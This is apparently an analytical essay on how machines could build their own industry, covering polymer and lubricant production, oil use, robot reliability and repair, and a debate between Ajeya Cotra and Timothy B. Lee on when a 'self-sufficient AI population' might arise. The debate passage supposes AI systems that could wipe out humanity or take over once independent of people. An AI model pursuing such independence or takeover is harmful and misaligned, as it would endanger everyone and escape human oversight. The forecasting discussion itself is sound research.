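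A methanol plant would eventually stop without fresh catalyst, but catalysts weigh little, so a system could import them for a long time. A kilogram of the usual copper and zinc catalyst can make roughly 20 tonnes of methanol before it wears out. The 14 tonnes of polyethylene that 15,000 Autofacs might need each year would take about 40 tonnes of methanol, and so about 2 kilograms of catalyst.

Small chemical plants are possible, but they cost more for each tonne they can make. Engineers often estimate that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, because a vessel that holds twice as much needs less than twice as much steel. By this rule, a plant with a thousandth of the capacity costs about one sixty-third as much, so each tonne of annual capacity costs about 16 times as much. The rule is rough over such a wide range, but it explains why companies build plants that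 make a million tonnes of ethylene a year. The 15,000 Autofacs would need only about 40 kilograms of polyethylene a day.

Companies and universities run pilot plants of that size, often with more staff per kilogram of product than a full-size plant. The extra work would be less of a problem for machines that could build many copies of the same small plant. But a pilot plant would need almost as many pumps, sensors and valves as a large one, to make only 80 grams of plastic per Autofac. Importing the insulation would make more sense until the machines also needed plastic for pipes, tanks and vehicles.

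These plastics and rubbers tolerate more impurities and manufacturing errors than chips do. An ethylene plant has to reduce some impurities to a few parts per million, while silicon for chips must be about a thousand times purer. A batch of polyethylene with chains of the wrong length may still insulate a wire, but a misaligned layer usually ruins a chip. Philip Metzger's plan for lunar industry also has machines making plastics before chips. Chip plants use some of the hardest polymers to make, including photoresists, but a system could make ordinary insulation and seals long before it could make those.

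## Making oils and lubricants, or doing without them

A machine's insulation and seals can last for years, but its oil slowly leaks or breaks down. Most lubricating oil comes from refineries that mainly make fuel and also supply naphtha for plastics. Machines could give up oil as a fuel much more easily than as a raw material or lubricant.

### What the world uses oil for

The world used about 105 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, according to OPEC estimates in FIPI's *Policy Economic Report* (2025). The shares below are approximate.

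| Use | Share of world oil use | What happens to the oil |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 80% | It burns |
| Chemical feedstock | 15% | It becomes plastic, rubber, solvent and other chemicals |
| Working fluid (lubricant, cutting fluid, hydraulic and transformer oil) | 0.7% | It circulates until it leaks or degrades |
| Asphalt, wax, carbon for electrodes and other products | 4% | Most of it ends up in roads and other solid products |

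The share for working fluids comes from world lubricant demand, which Statista puts at 35.6 million tonnes in 2022. A tonne is about 7.1 barrels, so

35.6 million × 7.1 ÷ 365 = 0.69 million barrels a day

American figures are similar. The US Energy Information Administration's *Use of Oil* lists 130,000 barrels of lubricants a day in 2016, also about 0.7 percent of the total. EPRINC's *U.S. Lubricants Supply & Demand* (2025) gives 200,000 barrels out of 18 million, or 1.1 percent.

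Transport made up 68 percent of US oil use in 2024, according to EIA's *U.S. petroleum products consumption by source and sector, 2024*. Electric motors can power much of that transport. In China, use of petrol and diesel barely changed in 2025, partly because of electric vehicles. Feedstock, which has few substitutes, accounted for almost all of the growth in the country's oil use, according to IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*.

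Electric vehicles don't need engine oil, but they still need lubricants. Lube Media reports that electric vehicles are raising demand in Germany for special gear oils and battery cooling fluids.

### How an oil film protects a machine

Even polished steel has microscopic peaks. When dry steel slides on steel, the peaks weld together and tear apart. Oil prevents this by keeping the surfaces apart. A turning shaft drags oil into the narrowing gap between it and its bearing, where pressure builds up and lifts the shaft onto a film of oil. The film is thicker when the shaft turns faster or the oil is more viscous.

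Engineers compare the film with the roughness of the surfaces:

*λ* = *h* ÷ √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

where *h* is the film's thickness and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the average roughness of the two surfaces. The peaks rarely touch when *λ* is above about 3, and touch constantly when it is below 1. In ball bearings and gears the film is often less than a micrometre thick. A film of 0.5 micrometres gives a *λ* of 3.5 if each surface has a roughness of 0.1 micrometres, but only 1.2 if the roughness is 0.3. A shop that can't grind its bearings smoothly therefore needs thicker oil, which wastes more power.

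The heat from friction is the friction coefficient times the load times the sliding speed. For a shaft that presses on a plain bearing with 500 newtons and slides at 3 metres a second, typical coefficients give:

| Condition | Friction coefficient | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Dry steel | 0.5 | 750 watts |
| Thin layer of additives on the steel | 0.1 | 150 watts |
| Full oil film | 0.01 | 15 watts |

A single dry bearing of this kind would use a quarter of the Autofac's 3 kilowatts.

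The oil film collapses whenever the shaft stops, so oil makers add chemicals that protect the metal until the film re-forms. Compounds of zinc, sulphur and phosphorus react with hot steel to form a thin layer that wears away in place of the metal. Other additives slow the oil's reaction with air, prevent rust or keep dirt suspended. Each additive needs its own process chain, though simpler versions exist. Machinists, for example, used to cut steel with lard oil heated with sulphur.

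When lubrication fails, the damage can speed up. Friction heats the oil, which makes it thinner and lets more of the peaks on the surfaces touch. In a ball bearing, the inner ring often heats and expands faster than the outer one, squeezing the balls until the bearing seizes. Gear teeth briefly weld together and tear pieces off each other. Dirt and metal particles do slower damage by pitting the surfaces. A robot with worn gears becomes less accurate long before it stops working.

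### The Autofac's missing lubricant

Lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6 percent of the Autofac's inputs, or 3.6 kilograms per copy. The starter pack in Feynman's later plan weighs about a kilogram and has no room for them, because the other non-steel materials already weigh 1.2 kilograms. The plan doesn't include a way to make them either.

The omission becomes important as the Autofacs multiply. Feynman imagines a billion of them. Building that many would take 3.6 million tonnes of fluid, a tenth of the world's current annual demand for lubricants.

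His figure is probably too high, because the US totals behind it include engine oil. Vehicles account for 54.3 percent of the lubricant market, according to GII's market report *Lubricants Market*. Leaving them out would reduce the 3.6 kilograms to about 1.6.

Another estimate comes from the milling centre in the European study, which uses 222.5 kilograms of oils and cooling lubricant a year, or 0.86 percent of its own weight. An Autofac would remove about five times as much metal per hour for its weight, and might run for twice as many hours. It would then use 8.6 percent of its weight a year, or about 0.4 kilograms in the five weeks it takes to make a copy. Its thinner metal chips would have more surface for fluid to cling to, which could raise the total to about 1.2 kilograms. That much fluid would double the weight of the starter pack.

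Recycling reduces the need further. If the Autofac recovers a share *r* of its fluid, the new fluid for each copy is

3.6 × (1 − *r*) kilograms

Recovering half of the 3.6 kilograms of fluid leaves 1.8 kilograms to supply, and recovering 90 percent leaves 0.36. But some fluid has to stay in the new machine's bearings and tanks. If 0.3 kilograms stays there, recovering 90 percent of the other 3.3 kilograms leaves 0.3 + 3.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 kilograms to supply.

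A robot could recover fluid by spinning the metal shavings in a drum, letting the grit settle and filtering what remains. Feynman also plans to reuse old lubricant to cool hot steel when hardening it. Filtering doesn't restore spent additives or remove the acids and sludge that form as oil ages, and bacteria grow in fluids that contain water. Cleaning old oil by distilling it in a vacuum and treating it with hydrogen would require building another plant, a re-refinery.

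### Oil from a refinery

Lubricants are mostly base oil, which refineries make from the heavier part of crude oil. They distil that part in a vacuum, because it would break down at the temperature needed to boil it at normal pressure. They then use solvents or hydrogen to remove or convert unwanted molecules. PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025) also lists processes that remove wax or rearrange its molecules, which keeps the oil liquid in the cold.

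A fault in one of these units can stop the others. On 29 June 2026 the Taiwanese refiner Formosa shut its base oil unit because trouble in the vacuum distillation unit had cut off its feedstock, according to Argus Media's *Taiwan's Formosa shuts base oil unit on upstream issue* (2026).

Base oil also competes with diesel. In late 2025, European refiners were making as much diesel as they could at the expense of base oil because diesel paid better, according to a trader quoted in S&P Global's *COMMODITIES 2026* (2025). The war with Iran then cut supplies from the Gulf. By June 2026, the price of the base oil used in common synthetic motor oils had more than tripled, according to NPR's *The war with Iran is making oil changes pricier* (2026).

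Fox 13's *Auto industry braces for motor oil shortage* cites an American lubricant makers' association as saying that three Gulf producers supply 44 percent of Group III, the highly refined base oil in many modern motor oils. Adevărul's *Penurie globală de ulei de motor pentru bolizi de lux* reports that the region has at most 20 percent of world capacity but supplied 47 percent of US imports in 2025. The 44 percent may therefore describe American supply better than world supply.

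In an economy that ran on electricity, diesel would no longer compete with lubricants, but the economy would also lose the fuel sales that now pay for most of the refinery. Machines that needed only lubricant would still have to build the distillation columns and find a use for the rest of the crude, probably as chemical feedstock.

### Making oil without crude

The Fischer-Tropsch process builds oil from carbon monoxide and hydrogen, over an iron or cobalt catalyst:

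*n*CO + (2*n* + 1)H₂ → C*ₙ*H₂*ₙ*₊₂ + *n*H₂O

The Pearl plant in Qatar used this process to make base oil from natural gas before Iranian attacks badly damaged it in 2026. The carbon monoxide can also be made from coal, or from carbon dioxide and hydrogen.

The process makes chains of many lengths. If *α* is the chance that a growing chain adds another carbon atom before it leaves the catalyst, the share of the product's weight in chains of *N* or more carbon atoms is

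*α*ᴺ⁻¹ × (*N*(1 − *α*) + *α*)

Lubricants need chains of at least about 20 carbon atoms. Chains this long make up 39 percent of the product when *α* is 0.9, and 74 percent when it is 0.95. Another reactor turns the waxy chains into oil that flows in the cold. A cracker could turn the lighter products into ethylene for plastics.

Making oil from carbon dioxide takes as much hydrogen per kilogram as making polyethylene does. If the total energy is also similar, at about 40 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, Feynman's 3.6 kilograms would take 144 kilowatt-hours. That is about 6 percent of what the Autofac uses while making a copy, provided the system can use the lighter products.

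A system that already makes ethylene could make polyalphaolefins, the oils in many high-performance lubricants. One plant joins five ethylene molecules into decene, and another joins about three decenes and adds hydrogen:

5C₂H₄ → C₁₀H₂₀

3C₁₀H₂₀ + H₂ → C₃₀H₆₂

These oils flow below −50°C and resist heat well, but they dissolve some additives poorly and can shrink rubber seals, so makers often blend in another type of oil. The first plant also makes chains of other lengths, and the second typically uses boron trifluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas, as its catalyst.

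Plant oils take much less chemistry to make. The ancient Egyptians greased chariot axles with animal fat, as Statista notes, and aircraft engines of the First World War ran on castor oil. Plant oil molecules cling to metal, which helps when the oil film is thin. A hectare of rapeseed yields about 1.4 tonnes of oil a year, so 15,000 Autofacs making one copy a month would need about 460 hectares, even without recycling. But plant oils react with air and turn gummy, and rapeseed oil can solidify in a hard frost. That would be a problem on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where Feynman wants to put the Autofacs.

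Algae could grow indoors there under electric lamps. As with plastics, though, this would take far more electricity than starting from hydrogen, almost nine times as much per kilogram of oil.

Silicone oil takes less energy to make than Fischer-Tropsch oil and could replace mineral oil in transformers. But it protects sliding steel poorly, because it doesn't form a strong layer when the film gets thin. It can also creep onto electrical contacts, where sparks turn it into insulating silica.

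### Running with less oil

Graphite and molybdenum disulphide are solid lubricants made of layers that slide easily over one another. Graphite needs water vapour or other gases between its layers, so it wears quickly in a vacuum. Molybdenum disulphide works well in a vacuum but wears faster in damp air. It is the main ore of molybdenum, so a system that mined the metal for tool steel would already have it.

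A solid film can't flow back into a worn spot or carry heat away. The distance it lasts is

distance = thickness ÷ (wear rate × pressure)

A solid lubricant film 10 micrometres thick lasts for 10 kilometres of sliding under a pressure of 10 newtons per square millimetre, assuming a good wear rate of 10⁻⁷ cubic millimetres per newton-metre. At that rate it would last about 12 days in a hinge moving continuously at 1 centimetre a second, but less than an hour on a shaft sliding at 3 metres a second. Solid lubricants therefore suit latches and slow joints better than fast spindles. A compromise is porous bronze soaked in oil, which releases a little oil as it warms up and can run for years without a refill.

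Gas bearings float a shaft on pressurised air, and magnetic bearings hold it up with electromagnets. Both avoid contact but carry less weight than oil. A typical air bearing supports about 20 newtons per square centimetre. The pull of a magnet is

pressure = *B*² ÷ (2*μ*₀)

where *B* is the magnetic field and *μ*₀ is a physical constant. A field of 1 tesla gives about 40 newtons per square centimetre, while an oil film can carry several hundred.

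Air bearings need clean compressed air and gaps of a few micrometres. Magnetic bearings replace oil with electronics, because they need sensors and chips that adjust the current thousands of times a second. Either kind could support a grinding spindle without oil, but a robot's gearboxes would still need grease because gear teeth have to press on one another.

Oil is easier to avoid in cutting. Machinists often cut cast iron dry, because the graphite in it acts as a lubricant and the chips crumble. Steel is harder to cut dry because the tool gets hotter. A standard formula relates cutting speed *V* to tool life *T*:

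*V* × *Tⁿ* = *C*

where *C* depends on the tool, the metal and the cooling. Typical values of *n* are 0.125 for high-speed steel tools and 0.25 for carbide. Suppose that cutting dry lowers *C* by 20 percent. At the same speed, a carbide tool would last 0.8⁴ = 41 percent as long, but a high-speed steel tool only 0.8⁸ = 17 percent. The Autofac would lose more than a modern shop by cutting dry, because it avoids carbide.

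Many shops use a cutting fluid of about 95 percent water and 5 percent oil. Water with washing soda cools the tool and slows rust but lubricates poorly. Shops can also spray a fine mist of oil onto the cutting edge. A full-size machine might use 20 millilitres of oil an hour this way, so one that removes metal at 1/25 of the rate might need 0.8 millilitres an hour. Over 400 hours of cutting, that comes to about 0.3 kilograms for each Autofac, most of which the machine can't recover.

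Water can also replace hydraulic oil, but it is about a thirtieth as viscous, so it leaks about thirty times as fast through the same gap. Leakage grows with the cube of the gap, so making the gap a third as wide would keep the leak about the same. The shop would need to make parts more accurately and use metals that don't rust. Using electric motors instead of hydraulics avoids the need for hydraulic oil.

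### Whether an automated economy would run out of oil

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that oil is "the one resource that would truly run short" in an automated economy. He expects the cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. The economy could then switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, which he thinks would lengthen its doubling time from about one year to nearly two. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, from the same series of calculations, estimates that the maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year when solar panels supply the electricity.

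In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder bases his estimate of the shortage on the 1,572 billion barrels of oil that people had extracted by 2024. He attributes about a third of this, or 500 billion barrels, to building the machines, buildings and other capital that exist today. Doubling this capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what the economy used in the meantime. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, which is enough to double the size of the economy but not to make it five times as large, since that would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion.

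Nearly all of this concerns fuel. Binder counts the energy that went into making steel, cement and buildings, and mentions chemical feedstock only in a list of other uses. If machines stopped burning oil, the remaining 1,500 billion barrels would last much longer:

| Oil use that continues | At today's rate | At ten times today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 39 years | 4 years |
| Chemical feedstock only | 260 years | 26 years |
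| Lubricants and other working fluids only | 6,000 years | 600 years |

One reader objected that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas. Binder replied that his limit applied only to today's production methods and that hydrogen and carbon dioxide could provide substitutes.

His electrification estimate is less convincing for feedstock. It assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fossil energy, because electric motors waste less energy than engines. But replacing oil as a feedstock takes about three units of electricity per unit of oil, since making a kilogram of plastic from carbon dioxide takes about 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity and the plastic contains only about 13 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy.

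If 80 of every 100 units of oil energy are fuel and 15 are feedstock, replacing both at Binder's ratio would take 95 ÷ 3 ≈ 32 units of electricity. With the higher figure for feedstock, it would take 80 ÷ 3 + 15 × 3 ≈ 72 units. An economy that made mostly machines would need less plastic for packaging and clothing, so the gap between these totals should be smaller. It could also keep using oil as feedstock and save the electricity needed to replace it. Lubricants would add about two units, even if machines made all of them from carbon dioxide.

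## Running and repairing the plants without people

A plant that made lubricant from carbon dioxide would run much the same way every hour of the year. Engineers designing it could list most of the adjustments it would need and program a computer to make them. Large chemical plants and rolling mills need few operators during normal production for the same reason.

Faults are harder because nobody can list them all. If the level reading for a tank drops, the cause may be a leak, a blocked pipe, a worn pump or a broken sensor. Pumping in more liquid makes up for a worn pump, but it loses more liquid if there is a leak and overfills the tank if the sensor is wrong. Someone has to inspect the equipment to find the cause and then repair it.

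### What people still do in automated plants

Large plants have faults every day. If a plant has 10,000 pumps, valves, motors and instruments, and each fails once in 20 years on average, there are

10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 failures a year

If each repair took 16 hours of work, the repairs would keep only about four people busy. Together, those four would need to know how to fix anything in the plant.

| Job | Why machines find it hard | What could make it easier |
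|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Different faults can produce the same readings | More sensors, and records from identical plants |
| Unplanned repair | Bolts rust, space is tight and the damage differs each time | Modules that a robot can swap whole |
| Overhaul | Crews do thousands of different jobs in a few weeks | Robots that move from plant to plant |
| Cleaning | Dirt collects where designers left no access | Smooth surfaces and built-in sprays |
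| Odd jobs at remote sites | No single job comes up often enough to justify a special machine | A general-purpose robot at each site |

Repairs also have to be quick. Suppose a production line has 30 machines, each breaks down once per 100 hours of running, and any breakdown stops the line. If each repair takes an hour, the line stands still for 30 hours for every 100 it runs, so it runs 77 percent of the time. If robots took five hours per repair, it would run only 40 percent of the time. Spare machines would help, but the system would have to build them too.

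Robots have started to take over some inspection. According to the trade site IIoT World, a humanoid robot patrolled a pharmaceutical cleanroom for 14 weeks, which cut human entries by 89 percent and sped up fault detection by 73 percent. No independent source has confirmed those figures, and the robot looked for faults but didn't repair them. Samsung wants robots to maintain its chip plants but doesn't plan to start using them until 2028.

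### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population", which depends on machines doing all of this work. The term means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra chose the milestone partly because AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also end their own existence.

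The milestone depends on whether machines are doing the work, as well as whether they could. If people still ran the power stations, even very capable AI systems might fail to build robots fast enough to take over. But Cotra thinks chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate their own work, and she doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back by more than a couple of years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about when this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

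Lee's main reason is that working prototypes take a long time to spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra sees a second route, in which very advanced AI skips ordinary robots and designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out, but thinks it could take decades to develop.

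### Hands, touch and control

Lee doubts that robots have good enough hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots have no touch data to learn from because engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. One reply is that robot hands could combine several weaker sensors, much as self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and laser ranging.

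Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies. Binder agrees, and points out that people do skilled work with crude hands. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. New factories also wouldn't need tools with handles and triggers, because a robot's arm could carry the tool directly.

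A test by the company Positronic helps to separate the two explanations. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, describes how a robot arm with a simple two-jawed gripper moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Four AI models from other developers took turns to control it, and the person running each trial didn't know which one was in use. People did the same job by hand and by controlling the arm remotely. The launch post for PhAIL gives these results:

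| Who or what did the picking | Items an hour | Share of items moved |
|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% |
| Person, controlling the arm | 330 | 100% |
| Best AI model | 64 | 48.5% |
| Worst AI model | 18 | 10.8% |

A person using the robot arm was four times slower than a person using their hands, and the best AI model was five times slower than the person using the arm. Arkhangelskiy gives a higher figure for the model, about seven times slower than a person using the arm, by counting each item the robot lost as taking the full four minutes allowed.

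The body and the control therefore reduced speed by similar amounts. But people using the arm moved every item, so its two jaws were enough. The best AI model moved less than half of the items in the time allowed. For simple picking, this supports Cotra and Binder's view. It is weaker evidence about repairs, where a robot might have to free a rusted bolt or feel whether a seal sits properly.

The best model also failed or needed help every four minutes on average. If each stop took a person one minute to sort out, that person could look after five arms. Together the arms would move

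5 × 64 × 4/5 = 256 items an hour

whereas the same person could move 1,331 by hand.

Better training might raise these scores considerably. Positronic used about 13 hours of demonstrations and each model's standard settings. The models did best with spoons, the object with the most training time. But they were sensitive to small changes. When the bins blocked part of a camera's view, one model's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points.

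Other tests give a similar range. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, reports success rates from 8 percent for a precise task with Lego to 65 percent for arranging objects. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a September 2026 claim by the American company Figure that its humanoids completed 56 percent of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9 percent. If both models ran on the same robot hardware, all of that gain came from better control.

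It is hard to tell how fast robot control is improving. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on models that control robots and found that most used 10 to 20 trials per task and gave no margin of error. A robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still fail 14 percent of the time in the long run. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds that no model leads every ranking and that older models stay near the top longer than older chatbots do. Either robotics is progressing more slowly than chatbots are, or the tests are too easy to show its progress.

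### Robots at work in factories

Robots do better in factories, where companies choose tasks that suit them. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Figure humanoid worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. It loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or one every 50 seconds. It repeated one operation in an area prepared for it, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. A different part, or one in an unexpected position, can slow or stop a humanoid.

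The carmaker Xiaomi reported that its humanoid robots fitted nuts for three hours in March 2026 with a success rate of 90.2 percent. Its president compared them to interns, according to Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*. By July Xiaomi claimed 98 percent, compared with about 99 percent for people. At one cycle every 76 seconds, this still means nearly eight failures in an eight-hour shift, twice as many as a person would have, according to CHIP Polska's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026).

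Even so, the failure rate fell almost fivefold in four months. If it kept falling that fast, it would reach one in 10,000 in a little over a year. Lee's experience with self-driving cars is a reason to doubt that it will. He says Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

Endurance is improving too, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves:

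- In a Siemens plant, a humanoid worked for over eight hours, completed more than 90 percent of its tasks and handled about 60 containers an hour, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). If each container counts as one task, it could have failed up to six times an hour.
- The Chinese company AGIBOT claimed nearly 100 percent success in a six-day production run that it streamed live, according to Wojciechowska (2026), in *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!*.
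- In November 2026 Xiaomi showed humanoids sorting car parts for about eight hours. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* notes that the company didn't publish the number of parts, the error rate or how often people stepped in, and that the video wasn't continuous.

AGIBOT also tried six humanoids in a less controlled place, a convenience store in Shanghai, for 24 hours. Four finished the shift. One couldn't stock the shelves, and another couldn't get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store. Repair work mostly involves unplanned situations, and Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, concludes that robots can largely do repetitive work in controlled settings but fail when they meet something unplanned.

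A repair also has many steps. If a robot gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 40-step repair

0.98⁴⁰ = 45 percent of the time

A person who got each step right 99 percent of the time but couldn't notice mistakes and try again would do only somewhat better, at 67 percent. So for repairs, a robot that recovers well from mistakes is more useful than one that rarely makes them. In an early example from Xiaomi's November video, a wheeled robot intervenes to deal with a dropped part.

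### Durability and the cost of repair

A robot that can do every job may still break down too often to be useful. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years and heals its own small injuries. Lee argues that nobody could afford to use a robot if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and it had to go back to the factory.

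Whatever the cost, robots can keep each other running only if each repair takes less robot labour than a robot supplies between breakdowns. Suppose a robot runs for 168 hours (a week) before it breaks down, and a skilled person could repair it in 8 hours. A robot working at a seventh of that person's speed would need 56 hours, so repairs would take up a third of all robot labour. If a repair took more than 168 hours of robot labour, the robots couldn't keep up even if they did nothing else. The system would also have to make the replacement motors and bearings.

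Companies publish little about breakdowns, but they sometimes report running hours. About a dozen humanoids load parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, an average of less than two hours a week each.

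A skilled worker needs about 15 seconds per part, so one could have loaded all 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks of work. Engineers spent part of the year teaching the robots, which needed about 15,000 practice attempts before they could grip the parts steadily. The robots' low hours therefore don't prove that they were unreliable.

AGIBOT has proposed a measure that would make such comparisons easier. It multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. The ZhaoFeng robots made 60 parts an hour and a skilled worker makes 240, so with the worker as the benchmark, the robots' 1,000 hours count as 250. Other humanoids are closer to human speed. The Chinese maker UBTech has admitted that its Walker S2 is about half as efficient as a person, according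 to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*.

Low speed and short hours would also keep current robots from paying for themselves as quickly as Binder estimates, which is six weeks for a $30,000 robot. He assumes that the robot works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, so it recovers its price in 1,000 hours. A robot that took two and a half times as long as a person, like those at ZhaoFeng, would need 2,500 hours. At the BMW robot's rate of use, that would take 22 months, even if repairs cost nothing. These trials don't refute Binder's estimate, because it is for robots run by much more capable AI.

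Cotra asked Lee whether, if production of good robots doubled every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is growing, but said that ease of repair doesn't follow such a curve. Scaling up production could also take years. City News Service puts Chinese humanoid shipments at about 62,500 for 2026. If shipments doubled every year, they would take nearly 11 years to reach 100 million a year, the low end of Lee's estimate of how many robots would be needed.

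A plant could avoid part of the problem by using fewer humanoids. Lee notes that simpler robots bolted to the floor are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair, and can do 90 percent of many tasks if someone brings them the parts. Conveyors and carts could bring the parts in a new factory, leaving fewer jobs for walking robots. Lee also concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if designers gave machines bigger knobs.

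### Unwritten know-how

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a certain defect, and much of this isn't in any textbook. AI systems might also lack this kind of knowledge, in chipmaking and throughout the economy.

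Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on these jobs, because automating them is profitable. She also argues that more capable AI could work out the missing knowledge by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

Lee questions the profit motive for removing a fab's remaining staff, because most routine work is already automatic and he isn't sure that the fab would run much faster without them. Collier and Cotra answer that the gain would come from building more fabs, since demand for AI chips is outgrowing supply and the United States lacks trained workers. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that what's scarce is the experts' knowledge, which companies would find hard to write down for a machine or a new employee.

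His thought experiment is harsher than a gradual handover, in which machines could record what experts do and ask them why. A plant that AI already ran would also have its own records of past faults. The danger is greatest for jobs that people do until they leave, especially rare jobs, because the machines would have seen few examples.

How well trial and error could replace lost know-how depends on how long each trial takes. A steelworks can test ten small melts in a few days. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so ten complete trials in a row would take about two and a half years. Engineers can test many steps separately and run several trials at once, but some defects appear only in the finished chip. Machines could therefore recover that know-how much faster in a machine shop or foundry than in a fab.

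The wartime rubber programme is an encouraging precedent, because American companies quickly learned to make butadiene on a large scale. But they had experienced chemists and builders to work out how.

### The last task at every site

Even if robots could do 99 percent of the work, Lee expects that people would have to be close by for the rest. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. If a copper mine in Chile needs someone for the last one percent, that person has to be at the mine, so a worker in Taiwan can't help.

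Collier noted that chip companies have a strong reason to automate their own fabs, but their many suppliers may have less reason to automate their plants. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs at around the same time. She points out that language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together because they were trained on a very broad range of text.

The number of people needed matters even if it isn't zero. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which AI directs about a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but he believes it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are varied and spread out. Cotra guesses that AI systems today also depend on tens of millions of people, though she says nobody has mapped this properly.

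Binder reaches a more optimistic conclusion about growth. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, the people who used to do those 19 can move to the remaining one. Output can then grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers:

possible growth = 1 ÷ share of work that people still do

He expects that engineers will probably have automated the last task by then. At one doubling a year, growing twentyfold takes a little over four years. That may not be long enough, because the tasks left until last are likely to be the hardest.

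Binder's formula assumes that people can divide their time freely between sites. Keeping one person at a site day and night takes about five workers, because a week has 168 hours and each worker covers about 35. The table applies this figure to two kinds of site, using made-up staff numbers.

| | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before automation | 100 | 20 |
| Work left if people do one task in 20 | 5 workers' worth | 1 worker's worth |
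| Workers needed to keep someone there | 5 | 5 |
| Possible growth in the number of sites | 20-fold | 4-fold |

Binder's argument holds at large sites. At small ones, growth stops at fourfold because workers spend most of their time waiting. Further automation wouldn't help either kind of site at first. Even if people did only one task in 100, each site would still need five workers until the machines could run with nobody there.

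Designers could loosen this limit. A site that can wait a day for help could share a travelling crew with others. Robots could replace a broken pump with a spare and send the broken one to a central workshop, where one skilled team would repair pumps from many mines. Expanding existing mines would need fewer crews than opening new ones. People could also control robots remotely, as they did in Positronic's test, so one operator could help at sites on several continents.

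All of these methods and Binder's twentyfold growth still rely on people somewhere, while Cotra's milestone involves no people at all. If a boulder jams the crusher at the only copper mine and no robot can clear it, the factories that need copper will stop when their stocks run out, even if machines do the other 99 percent of the work.

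## In what order to build the industry, and how fast it could grow

A plan for machines to build up their own industry has to settle which materials they make first and which they keep importing. The choice matters most on the Moon, where every import is expensive. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a small set of machines near a lunar pole and improving it over six generations, until it can make everything itself.

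### Six generations on the Moon

The first set would weigh 7.7 tonnes. It would include five small excavators, a chemical plant for gases and another for solids, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. To cope with a delay of about 2.5 seconds, people on Earth would operate the robots through a virtual copy of the site, and the real robots would imitate the movements made there.

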